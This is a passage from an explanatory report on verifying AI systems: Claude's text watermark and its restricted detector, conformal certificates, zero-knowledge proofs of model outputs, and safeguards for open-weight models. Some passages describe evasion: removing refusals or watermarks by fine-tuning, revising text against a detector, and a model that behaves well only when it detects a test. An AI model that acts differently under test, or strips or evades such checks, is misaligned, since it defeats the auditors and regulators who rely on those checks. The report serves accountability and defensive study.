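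### Whether the promised detector exists

In its August explanation, Anthropic promised that a detection API would come "soon", but by early December the general public still had no way to detect marked text. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, describes text detection as in "private preview". Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that must check their own output. Stellman (2026) reported on 20 November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people could not test for the mark.

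By contrast, anyone can check pictures and other files for Anthropic's signed metadata, using either Anthropic's free public tool or any other software that supports the C2PA standard.

Restricting access to a text detector makes sense, because a cheat with unlimited use could keep revising an essay until the detector no longer found the watermark. But the restriction favours institutions over individuals. A university can apply to use the detector, while the help page doesn't say how a student accused by the university could get access.

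In early December the help page listed 19 models with text watermarks, including many from before August. For six of the older ones, according to the page, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. But Anthropic has not published the detector's error rates, which an accused student would most need to know.

### Nine wrong accusations

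Suppose a university checks 1,000 short essays, and 100 of them contain a watermark. At the rates that Nemecek and colleagues measured for the published method on 200-token passages, 39 per cent detection and 1 per cent false positives, the university would get these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 marked essays | 39 | 61 |
| 900 unmarked essays | 9 | 891 |

The detector flags 48 essays, and 9 of those flags, nearly one in five, are wrong. Claude's own detector may do better or worse. The 39 correct flags show only that the model chose some of the words, so some of those students may have used the model to translate, which the university allowed.

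The nine innocent students would probably appeal to the university first. An appeals panel can look at drafts and notes, ask a student to explain the argument, and decide that the detector was wrong. But the panel cannot easily find out why, because it did not set the detection threshold and cannot inspect the watermark key.

The students could also complain to the provider, which built the detector and decides who may use it. Nemecek and colleagues object that people must then challenge a finding through the company that produced it. A provider may investigate honestly, but it has an interest in defending its product.

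A public authority could investigate further. In the July amendments, the European Union gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include Claude. The office can act on a complaint. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, order the company to give access to its systems and appoint independent auditors. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

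But the office would examine whether the provider had complied with the Act. If it found the detector badly calibrated, it could order an improvement and impose a fine, but it would still be up to the university to withdraw its accusation. The provider has a right to defend itself in those proceedings and to challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, while these provisions give the student no comparable hearing about the essay. The student could take the university to an ordinary court, where the judge would also have to consider who is responsible for a false attribution.

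### Five requirements for outside checks

Nemecek and colleagues propose five changes to make the marks and detectors open to checking:

1. **Comparable output.** Providers release matching answers with and without the watermark, and a detector that reports its score as well as its verdict.
2. **Settings.** Providers disclose which version of the method they run and how strongly. They also state whether they switch it off for predictable text such as code, and how much output this leaves unmarked.
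3. **Audits.** An accredited body examines how providers manage their keys. Providers publish their detectors' error rates, and people can dispute a result without relying on the provider alone.
4. **A shared test.** Everyone measures watermarks in the same way, with separate results for each language and type of content.
5. **A common interface.** People can submit a text to every provider's detector in the same way and get a score with a stated error rate.

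A provider could meet the first two on its own with little extra work. It can already generate text with the watermark off, and its detector already calculates a score before turning it into a verdict. Nemecek and colleagues argue that publishing the settings would not help attackers, because successful removal methods don't use them. Publishing the score is riskier, because a cheat could use a precise number to check whether each revision was helping. Giving detailed scores only to accredited testers would reduce that danger.

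The common interface addresses a problem that will grow as people use several models on one document. If an employee drafts a report with Gemini and polishes it with Claude, each company can look only for its own watermark. At present, someone checking the report has to ask both companies and compare results from tests that may have different error rates.

### An auditable certificate

Delbianco and colleagues propose a more detailed design for the provider's evidence. Before releasing a detector, the provider would issue a certificate listing the models, languages, text lengths and kinds of editing it had tested, along with the results, including failures. Each later check would produce a signed report tied to the exact text. The provider would watch for changes in performance and issue a new version whenever it altered the model or the detector.

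The detector would give one of three answers: watermark supported, watermark not supported, or inconclusive. It would reach them through a statistical technique called conformal prediction:

1. The provider collects marked and unmarked texts whose history it knows. It groups them by features that affect the score, such as language, length, predictability and amount of editing.
2. It scores these texts and makes no further changes to the detector.
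3. For a disputed text, the detector counts the unmarked texts in the same group that score at least as high. It adds one to that count and divides by one more than the number of unmarked texts.
4. It does the same with the marked texts, this time counting those that score no higher than the disputed one.
5. It rules out "unmarked" if the first fraction is at or below a chosen limit, such as 1 per cent. It rules out "marked" if the second is at or below another limit, such as 10 per cent.
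6. If only one possibility remains, the detector reports it. If both remain, or neither does, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose a group contains 499 unmarked and 499 marked texts. If three unmarked texts score at least as high as the disputed essay, the first fraction is 4/500, or 0.8 per cent, which rules out "unmarked". If 200 marked texts score no higher than the essay, the second fraction is 201/500, or about 40 per cent, so "marked" remains possible. The detector therefore reports that the evidence supports a watermark.

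The different limits reflect a judgement that a false accusation is worse than a missed watermark. But they do not protect the nine students, because a 1 per cent limit still allows about nine false attributions among 900 unmarked essays. A limit of 0.1 per cent would reduce the number to about one, but the provider would need at least 999 unmarked texts in every group, and the detector would reach a firm answer on fewer of the marked essays.

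Delbianco and colleagues tested watermark detection on simulated text. When they replaced one token in ten, the detector supported the watermark in only 24 per cent of marked texts of 200 tokens, and about two-thirds of the results were inconclusive. At the same replacement rate, it supported the watermark in 90 per cent of texts of 3,200 tokens. When they scored edited texts against a group of unedited ones, the detector wrongly rejected between 80 and nearly 100 per cent of the marked texts. The simulation used a simplified watermark and random substitutions, and real writing is less orderly, so these figures are better read as a warning about short and edited texts than as a forecast.

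The signed report would help an accused student by showing which text the university had tested, which version of the detector it had used, and whether the provider had tested that version on similar writing. An independent assessor could then repeat the check.

Delbianco and colleagues insist that no report should present its score as the probability that AI wrote the text. Anthropic put it more loosely in its August explanation, writing that a check lets one "assign a probability" that Claude generated it. Any such probability also depends on how many students use the model, which the detector cannot measure. The certificate also cannot settle how much proof a university needs before it punishes someone, which is a matter for law and the university's own rules.

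### Whether standards and competition will supply the checks

Nemecek and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of verification, not to watermarking itself. Article 50 requires a mark that others can detect, but it does not require a shared test, an independent audit or a detector outside the provider's control.

The AI Office can already appoint auditors and demand access to a provider's system, so it could investigate whether Anthropic uses different keys for different customers. Article 50 also lets the Commission impose binding common rules if the Code proves inadequate. But the office has no agreed test to apply, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same detector.

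Standards may well supply that test. The C2PA record in a Claude file is a good precedent because companies agreed on a format, and anyone can now read the record without Anthropic's permission. Text watermarks are harder to standardize because a provider must keep its key secret, but companies could use a common interface without sharing their keys. It will be clear by the February 2027 deadline whether the Code's signatories can agree on one.

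Competition between providers is less likely to produce an open and accurate detector. Teachers, editors and accused students would benefit most from one, but they are often not the customers who pay for the model. Many of the users who protested in August wanted no watermark at all, so a provider competing for their money has more reason to mark its text faintly than to let outsiders measure the mark. Businesses that must check their own output have some bargaining power, and Anthropic has given some of them access to its detector.

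Neither standards nor competition would give the nine students a hearing. A university could provide one fairly cheaply by refusing to punish anyone on a detector's result alone, giving accused students the signed report, and paying an independent assessor to repeat the test. If universities will not do this voluntarily, a legislature would have to require it.

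## What a zero-knowledge proof can show about a model

An independent assessor who repeats a university's watermark test still has to trust the provider's detector and secret key. Zero-knowledge proofs suit cases like this, where one party keeps a secret and another doubts the first party's claims about it. They can establish some facts about a model with great certainty, but often not the facts a court or regulator needs.

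### Prover and verifier

The side that keeps the secret is the prover, and the side that needs convincing is the verifier. A firm that sells software for screening job applications could be the prover, with its model's weights as the secret and a customer or regulator as the verifier. A zero-knowledge proof system has three properties:

- Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement.
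- Soundness means that a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.
- Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses the standard cryptographic definition of "almost no chance", which is that the chance must be negligible. As n, the strength of the security settings, grows, the chance must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and the inverse of every other polynomial in n. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts this chance, called the soundness error, at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about 1 in 10³¹, for a proof system for language models.

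A proof is zero-knowledge if someone who does not know the secret could write a fake record of the proof that no realistic computer could tell from a real one. Because verifiers could write such a record themselves, a real one teaches them nothing about the secret. This does not undermine soundness, because the person writing the fake can do things that a real prover cannot, such as choose the verifier's random questions in advance.

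A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

### How a company proves that its model gave an answer

A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular answer. It takes five steps:

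1. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It converts the model to whole numbers. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can depend on the order in which a chip adds them, so the same prompt may not always give the same answer.
3. It rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications in a finite field.
4. It runs the model, records every intermediate value, and generates a proof from this record and the weights.
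5. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer, without seeing the weights.

A finite field is a number system with a limited set of numbers. One example has only the whole numbers from 0 to 6, and larger results wrap round like hours on a clock, so 5 + 4 is 2. Sable's field has about 2.1 billion numbers. A cheat could exploit wrapping, because an equation may hold in the field but be false in ordinary arithmetic. Sable therefore also proves that no number in the calculation grows large enough to wrap.

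*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) writes the statement to be proved as C(x, w) = y, where C is the calculation, x is the public input, y is the public output, and w is everything the company keeps secret. The proof shows that the company knows some w that makes the equation true.

Some parts of a language model are awkward to express as additions and multiplications, such as the exponentials that turn its scores into probabilities. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual solution, a lookup. Both sides agree in advance on a table of inputs and their correct outputs, and the company proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

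### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a language model's calculation consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A verifier can check such a product with much less work than it takes to compute. Suppose the prover says that A times B equals C, where a semicolon separates the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The verifier picks a random pair of numbers r, say (1, 2), and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr:

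1. Br = (5×1 + 6×2, 7×1 + 8×2) = (17, 23)
2. A(Br) = (1×17 + 2×23, 3×17 + 4×23) = (63, 143)
3. Cr = (19×1 + 22×2, 43×1 + 50×2) = (63, 143)

The results agree. If the prover had given 51 instead of 50 as the last number in C, the third line would have come to (63, 145), and the verifier would have caught the error.

The prover must not know r in advance. If it knew that r would be (1, 2), it could change the second row of C to (45, 49), and the two errors would cancel because 45×1 + 49×2 is also 143. With r = (1, 3), the check would catch the change, since the false row gives 192 and the true one 193. In general, errors of d₁ and d₂ in a row go undetected only if d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ = 0. If the verifier draws both parts of r at random from a field as large as Sable's, a wrong C passes at most about once in two billion attempts.

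Multiplying two n by n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes 3n². The check is slower for 2 by 2 matrices, at 12 multiplications against 8, but it saves work on large ones. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method needs about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million, nearly 1,400 times fewer.

This check, named after Rūsiņš Freivalds, hides nothing by itself. The verifier has to see all three matrices, so if B contains the model's weights, the company has to reveal them. But the same idea, testing a large claim at a random point, also works on data that stays behind a commitment, mainly through a method called sumcheck. Each number in a matrix product is a sum, and sumcheck checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, each with a new random challenge. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. Zero-knowledge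 systems add random masks so that the values they reveal along the way disclose nothing about the weights.

The two sides do not need to exchange messages for this, because the prover can compute each challenge by hashing everything it has committed to so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. A dishonest prover cannot choose false numbers to suit the challenge, because changing the numbers changes the challenge. Anyone can then check the finished proof, even years later.

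### Four statements about a model

A firm that advertises a "cryptographically verified" model could mean at least four different things:

1. The model gave this output for this input.
2. The model got this score on this test.
3. The company trained the model on this data.
4. The model meets this definition of fairness.

Researchers have made the most progress on proving outputs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. The company suggests that such proofs could help to verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. According to Solberg, FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400.7 billion weights, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. An earlier system, zkLLM, reached 13 billion. *zkLLMPoT* (2026)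 describes a way to prove that committed weights achieve a stated test score on inputs that an auditor chose. VeriLoRA, one of the training systems in Xia and colleagues' survey, proves steps of fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model.

| What the proof shows | System | Model size (weights) | Time to prove | Proof size and time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |
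| Output | Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB; 19 seconds |
| Output | zkLLM | 7 billion | 388.3 seconds | 183 kB; 2.36 seconds |
| Test score | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for one 512-token input | Under half a second |
| Training | VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step | Checking takes 14 to 31 per cent as long as proving |

These systems ran on different hardware with different security settings, so the table gives a rough idea of scale, not a ranking.

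Generating a proof still takes far longer than running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary installation needs to process the same prompt. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its whole-number model. Solberg prices a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that price, a provider with a million such requests a day would pay $64,000 a day to prove them all, or $64 a day to prove one in a thousand.

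Intermediate values account for much of the computing resources a proof needs. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The proof fits on a single GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. The computing resources needed to open the commitment to the weights hardly changed when they lengthened the input from 64 to 2,048 tokens.

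#### Outputs

"The model gave this output" can mean several things. Solberg, who designed a competing system, points out that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. This setting does not check the random draw that chatbots use to choose their words, and a reply that someone has cut short still verifies as a shorter reply. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random draw and the point where the model stopped.

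Both systems prove facts about a whole-number copy of the model, and the copy doesn't always agree with the original. The most likely next token in Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B differs from the original's in 13.7 per cent of positions. FlashProve's copy differs from its original in 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another. Still, Sable's copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

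A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the copy to its customers. Song points out that if the provider serves the original instead, it will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer. A missing proof would then be poor evidence of cheating. It would also leak a little information, because whether the provider can produce a proof depends on values meant to stay hidden.

Song's own system proves facts about the model that customers actually use. It commits to the original weights and the provider's hidden instructions, lets the model run normally, and then checks a random sample of the calculation, allowing for rounding. This approach gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings it is designed to catch a provider only when at least half of the calculation or half of the tokens are wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would require about 6.6 times the resources for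 each proof. The design has also had less testing at scale, since Song's main full demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

#### Test scores

In 2024, South and colleagues proved test scores for much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* applies the idea to language models. At 131 seconds per input, proving a score on a 1,000-question test would take about 36 hours on one GPU. A firm could practically do this once for each new version of its model, but not for every customer. The actual time may be longer, because *zkLLMPoT* added up timings of individual operations on artificial data instead of running a complete model.

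#### Training data

The most thorough way to prove how a company trained a model is to prove every training step. Proving 1,000 steps with VeriLoRA would take 34 to 69 hours. That may be tolerable for a hospital that adapts an existing model to its own records, but the proof would not cover how somebody else trained the original model.

ZKPROV, by Namazi and colleagues, ties a model to a signed dataset, such as records that a hospital has approved, without proving the training steps. It produces its proofs in under a second, but gives only a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its present state without exposure to that data. This is useful to a doctor who wants answers based on the hospital's own patients, but less useful to a novelist who suspects that a company copied her books, because the model may also have been exposed to data outside the approved set.

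ZkAudit comes closer to what the novelist needs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes its two stages. First, the company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can then ask questions about the data, and the company proves each answer. An auditor could therefore search for a copyrighted work without seeing the rest of the training data. But the survey's only examples of models that ZkAudit supports are an image classifier and a recommendation system, both far smaller than today's language models.

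#### Fairness

None of the nine systems that Xia and colleagues tabulate proves that a model is fair, and most published fairness systems are for simpler models. Confidential-PROFITT proves that a company trained a decision tree, a kind of flow chart, under fairness constraints, without revealing the tree or the data. *Certified but Private* (2026) cites two systems for neural networks, FairProof and FairZK. Toreini and colleagues leave the model out of the proof. In their approach, people submit encrypted records of the decisions, with proofs that the records are well formed, and anyone can compute the fairness measures from a public board. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, this approach works with more than 1,000 participants.

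### Proofs compared with hardware attestation

Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as needing more research. None of the four providers in the study offered them as a product, and Ansari considered them far too slow for the most advanced models. The evidence dates from 22 May 2026, more than five months before Anthropic announced FlashProve, so Ansari's remark that researchers had demonstrated such proofs only for small models is out of date. The rating still looks about right, because FlashProve is a prototype and its proofs still require a lot of computation.

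Hardware attestation, which Ansari rated as two or three years from use, takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. The model runs at close to its usual speed inside a protected part of the chip, and the chip signs a statement about the software. Nobody has to convert the model to whole numbers, so the attested model can be the one that customers use. Google sold the underlying technology in May, but none of the four providers offered attested answers through its API. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design for related hardware protection, in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy may read customers' encrypted data.

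But the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song objects that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer's secret keys and internal software, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as its timing. The method also works only on particular GPUs, which excludes Google's and Amazon's AI chips. A bank checking a supplier may reasonably trust Nvidia, but a government that distrusts the country where the chips were designed has a much better reason to pay for proofs.

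In an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, the prover has to know the test questions to run the model on them. With attestation, protected hardware can hide both the weights from the examiner and the questions from the developer, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes. Researchers have already built a prototype. An examiner who wants to reuse secret questions would probably prefer attestation.

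Proving only a sample of a model's calculation takes less work than proving all of it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the calculation into pieces, fixes them all with commitments, and then proves a few at random. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, making the commitments and proofs took 28 seconds and checking them took 0.16 seconds. On a larger model, sampling five of 45 pieces cut the work to 22 per cent of that needed for a full proof, but a single faulty piece had only an 11 per cent chance of being in the sample. A provider that ran the wrong model throughout would produce many faulty pieces and be much easier to catch.

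### What the proofs take for granted

Proofs rely on certain mathematical problems being too hard for any realistic computer to solve. The two most relevant here are the discrete logarithm problem, which involves working out how many times a known operation has been repeated, and finding a hash collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash. Anyone who could solve the problem a commitment relies on could open it to different weights from the ones they had committed to, and so swap models unnoticed.

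ZKPROV, zkLLM and VeriLoRA use elliptic curves, so their security depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could compute them. Sable and FlashProve use hashes and error-correcting codes instead. In November 2026, Xia and colleagues still considered systems of this kind plausibly safe against quantum computers.

A theoretical breakthrough about hard problems in general would break these proof systems only if it led to a practical way of finding hash collisions or discrete logarithms at the sizes engineers use, and none of the 2026 results discussed here provides one. A regulator that expects to rely on a proof for decades should still prefer a system whose assumptions it can replace, or keep the underlying records so that the company can prove the statement again.

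Mistakes in design and programming are a more immediate worry. Solberg shows that LogUp, a common lookup technique, stops being sound when a proof contains more lookups than the field has numbers. A 16,384-token sequence through a 32-billion-weight model needs about 700 billion lookups, and Sable's field has only 2.1 billion numbers, so Sable must split them into batches. Computer-checked proofs can rule out many such errors. FlashProve's designers proved in the language Lean that their protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, but they only tested the programs that carry it out.

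Some systems also depend on the honesty of whoever sets them up. The commitment scheme in ZKPROV needs a secret number during setup, and anyone who kept it could later forge proofs. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore recommend considering whether a system has a transparent setup, which needs no such secret.

### From a valid proof to legal compliance

Suppose a law forbids unfair discrimination in recruitment, and the screening firm has a valid proof that its model scored 95 per cent on a test for racial bias. But if the firm chose the test and the sample applications itself, it could have tried twenty tests and published the proof for the best result. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the test questions after the firm has committed to its weights.

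Even a good test can fail if the software recognises it. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the 2015 discovery that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. A zero-knowledge proof could have correctly shown that the cars on sale ran the same software as the cars tested, but it would not have exposed the fraud. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test poses the same problem, so examiners want realistic questions that the developer has not seen.

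#### The model that customers get

Customers also learn little from a proof about one model if the firm uses another for their requests. The firm could prove every answer, but spot checks are much cheaper. Suppose the firm secretly uses a worse model for 1 per cent of requests. If it has to keep a committed record of its answers and prove any that an auditor picks, 300 random picks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one answer from the worse model. At Sable's price for long requests, those proofs would cost about $19. But random checks would probably miss a firm that mistreated only a handful of people, so those people would need a right to demand proofs themselves.

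A proof must also be tied to the right request and model version. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers, and imagined a marketplace that pays workers according to those scores. They changed the information around an ordinary proof of inference in six ways, of the kind that would attach a real score to the wrong request or model version. The proof remained valid every time because it covered only the calculation. Their own system rejects all six changes. For models with 1 to 8 billion weights, it takes 50 to 206 seconds to produce a proof and 2 to 5 seconds to check one. However, the proof doesn't cover the earlier step in which other software turns the text into numbers, so it wouldn't reveal an error there.

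A model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. A firm could add a hidden instruction to favour applicants from certain universities, and a proof that covered only the weights would still pass. Song's design also commits to hidden instructions. A regulator who asks for a proof should therefore specify everything that can change the model's answer.

#### Inputs that nobody tested

A score describes the model's answers to the questions in the test. If the test contains no applications from people who changed careers at fifty, the proof doesn't show how the model treats them. Researchers are trying to certify more than test scores. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) develops certificates of how well a model performs on data outside its training set. If the company trusts an auditor with its training data, the certificates rely on the company having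 trained the model honestly. A regulator that suspects cheating would need the paper's other setting, in which the company and the verifier distrust each other and the company has to prove its certificate cryptographically.

#### Standards that are not formulas

Applying legal words such as "unfair" takes judgement, and mathematicians have several rival definitions of fairness. Toreini and colleagues' system can measure two of them. Demographic parity requires the software to select the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires it to have the same error rates for each group, both among qualified applicants and among unqualified ones.

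Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 in one group and 30 in the other are qualified. Software that selects exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equalized odds because it makes no mistakes. But it fails demographic parity because it selects 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. Software can meet both definitions here only if it is equally likely to select qualified and unqualified people, as when it picks names at random. A firm whose software favours qualified applicants could therefore prove that it met one definition, but not both.

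A proof cannot show which definition the law requires or whether the label "qualified" was fair, since the firm may have taken that label from the decisions of biased managers. Liao and colleagues do not claim to prove that a model is unbiased or well trained.

### The auditors' reply

Scaramuzza and colleagues accept that a proof does not establish compliance. They describe it as evidence about a well-defined calculation, which an auditor weighs when deciding whether a company has obeyed the law. Auditors already use bank statements this way. A bank statement does not prove that a company's accounts are honest, but the accounts would be hard to audit without one.

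An audit of the screening firm might run like this:

1. The firm registers a commitment to its weights, settings and hidden instructions.
2. The auditor writes a new test and sends it to the firm.
3. The firm runs the test and proves the score.
4. Over the following year, the auditor picks real answers at random, and the firm proves that the registered model produced them.
5. An official considers the proofs together with applicants' complaints and the demands of the job, and decides whether the firm has broken the law.

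With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor gets strong evidence about the model's score without taking possession of the firm's most valuable secret, and the firm cannot quietly replace the model afterwards. Scaramuzza and colleagues think full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to on-demand audits like this one, where a delay of minutes or hours does little harm. They would use lighter methods, such as sampling, for a constant stream of answers.

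Still, the first four steps need the firm's cooperation. A firm that expects a bad score can refuse to prove anything, unless a law requires it to take the test and penalises it for a missing proof. That law would have to allow for honest failures, because a firm that serves the original version of its model will sometimes be unable to prove a genuine answer. It would also have to set out who hears the firm's explanation.

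## Whether open code and open weights strengthen a safeguard

An auditor depends less on a company's cooperation if outsiders can inspect the safeguard. People use "open" for three things. Open safeguard code is software that anyone can read and run, such as the program that adds a watermark. An open standard is a published specification that lets different companies' products work together. Open weights are the trained model, which anyone can download. Open code and open standards usually make a safeguard easier to trust. Open weights let researchers study a model closely, but they also give control of its safeguards to whoever downloads it.

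| Safeguard | What is open | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch on a hosted model | Usually only the provider's written policy | The controls, which the provider runs itself |
| SynthID-Text watermark | The code that adds and detects the mark | Each provider's keys and settings |
| C2PA signed metadata | The standard | The signers' private keys |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Much of the software, including Anthropic's FlashProve | The weights, if the company keeps them secret |

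### Why a safeguard should survive publication

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained its design. Security should rest on the key, because an army can change a stolen key much more easily than the whole system. The same reasoning supports publishing the design of a watermark or a proof system. Outsiders can then look for mistakes, and a small company can reuse a tested design instead of inventing a weaker one.

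Nemecek and colleagues were able to measure SynthID-Text because Google had released its code, which is now part of a widely used open-source library.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies less well to filters that block dangerous requests. Such a filter has no key to keep secret, and someone with a full copy could practise evading it without the provider noticing. A provider therefore has a better reason to hide its filter than to hide the design of its watermark.

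### Watermarks that anyone can check

An ordinary text watermark uses the same secret key to make the mark and to find it, so a provider that published the key would let everyone forge the mark. A publicly verifiable watermark separates the two jobs. Anyone with the public key can check the mark, as Nemecek and colleagues explain, but cannot forge it. One way to build such a watermark is to hide a digital signature in the text:

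1. The provider keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key.
2. The model writes an opening passage, and the provider's software signs it with the private key.
3. As the model continues, the software chooses wordings that encode the signature, bit by bit.
4. A reader's software recovers the bits and uses the public key to check that they are a valid signature of the opening passage.

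With a public detector, a student accused of cheating could run the test herself, but cheats could use it too. Embedding a signature also requires a long text, since signatures typically take several hundred bits. If each bit needed five tokens, a 400-bit signature would fill 2,000 tokens, ten times the length at which the EU's Code of Practice starts to expect a watermark. Edits can damage the signature, and repairing it requires spare bits, which take up even more text.

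This kind of watermark determines who can check a text for the mark, but a person running open weights can still leave the mark out, as with SynthID-Text. The publisher also cannot safely include the private key in the download, because anyone who had it could forge the mark.

The Code's second draft took a similar approach to pictures, sound and video, requiring a watermark that the public could read, according to the law firm commentary *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (Freshfields, 2026). The final version makes this one of four ways for a provider to meet the February 2027 deadline for interoperable detectors. The readable mark would show which company's detector to use. A provider can instead offer a standard interface that passes each query to the right detector, join other signatories in running a shared detector, or find another solution that works as well. A mark that everyone can read may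 still be easy to forge, so it would not necessarily offer the protection of a signature.

### What the person running the weights controls

Ansari found that fine-tuning a model can remove the protections its developer trained into it. Protections outside the model can survive, depending on who controls them.

| Where the safeguard sits | Example | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights | A trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests | Can remove it |
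| In the program that runs the model | A rule about which tools an agent may use | None, unless the same person controls the program |
| On the provider's platform | A separate filter, or the power to suspend an account | None, unless the same person controls the platform |

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home controls all three, and no outside system monitors what they do. Ansari rated output filters inadequate against a moderately capable person who retrains a model, and off-switches inadequate against a highly capable one. These ratings are deliberately pessimistic because they don't count the parts of a safeguard that are outside the model and may survive. Hardware attestation does better because it can reveal that an altered model is running, but a home user doesn't have to show the attestation to anyone.

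*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Developers can release filters and similar tools with the weights, which help honest users, but anyone with the model can easily switch them off. Developers also cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone.

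Most users would not need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a skilled team can do this and publish the result for others to download. They also warn that users can strip out watermarks built into the weights, although some of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, and so have a commercial interest in openness.

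Open weights help researchers build better safeguards. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, test a model with the same tools that attackers have, and examine its inner workings, which an API does not expose. One of the most durable defences researchers have studied is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, since a user cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. In recent studies, models trained this way resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information, and filtering works better against biological weapons than against fraud, because a model that can write good letters can also write fraudulent ones.

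### The open-weight paradox

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) accepts that people can remove a model's safeguards but argues that restricting access to open weights may make matters worse. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes mainly about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the GPUs that advanced AI needs. Elsewhere, a small open-weight model on an ordinary server may be the only AI that does not depend on a foreign company. Gomes expects that if governments restricted such models without offering a monitored alternative, people would turn to unofficial tools, foreign cloud services and providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. Officials would then see less of how people used AI, and the danger might not fall.

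Gomes adds that restrictions address only part of the problem, because customers can also remove safeguards from a hosted model by fine-tuning it, if the provider allows this.

The evidence that restriction pushes use elsewhere is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips past American export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither measures what happens when a government restricts open weights.

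Gomes would instead put the controls in chips, starting with three rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs. The most capable models would run only on approved installations, which would prevent unauthorised copying. Chips would also report regularly to an authority and lose some of their abilities if they didn't.

The second rule is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, since a model that nobody can freely copy is not really open. The smuggling evidence also weakens the case for the remedy, because people who smuggle chips to avoid export controls might smuggle unmonitored chips too. Gomes concedes that older chips would stay outside the scheme for years.

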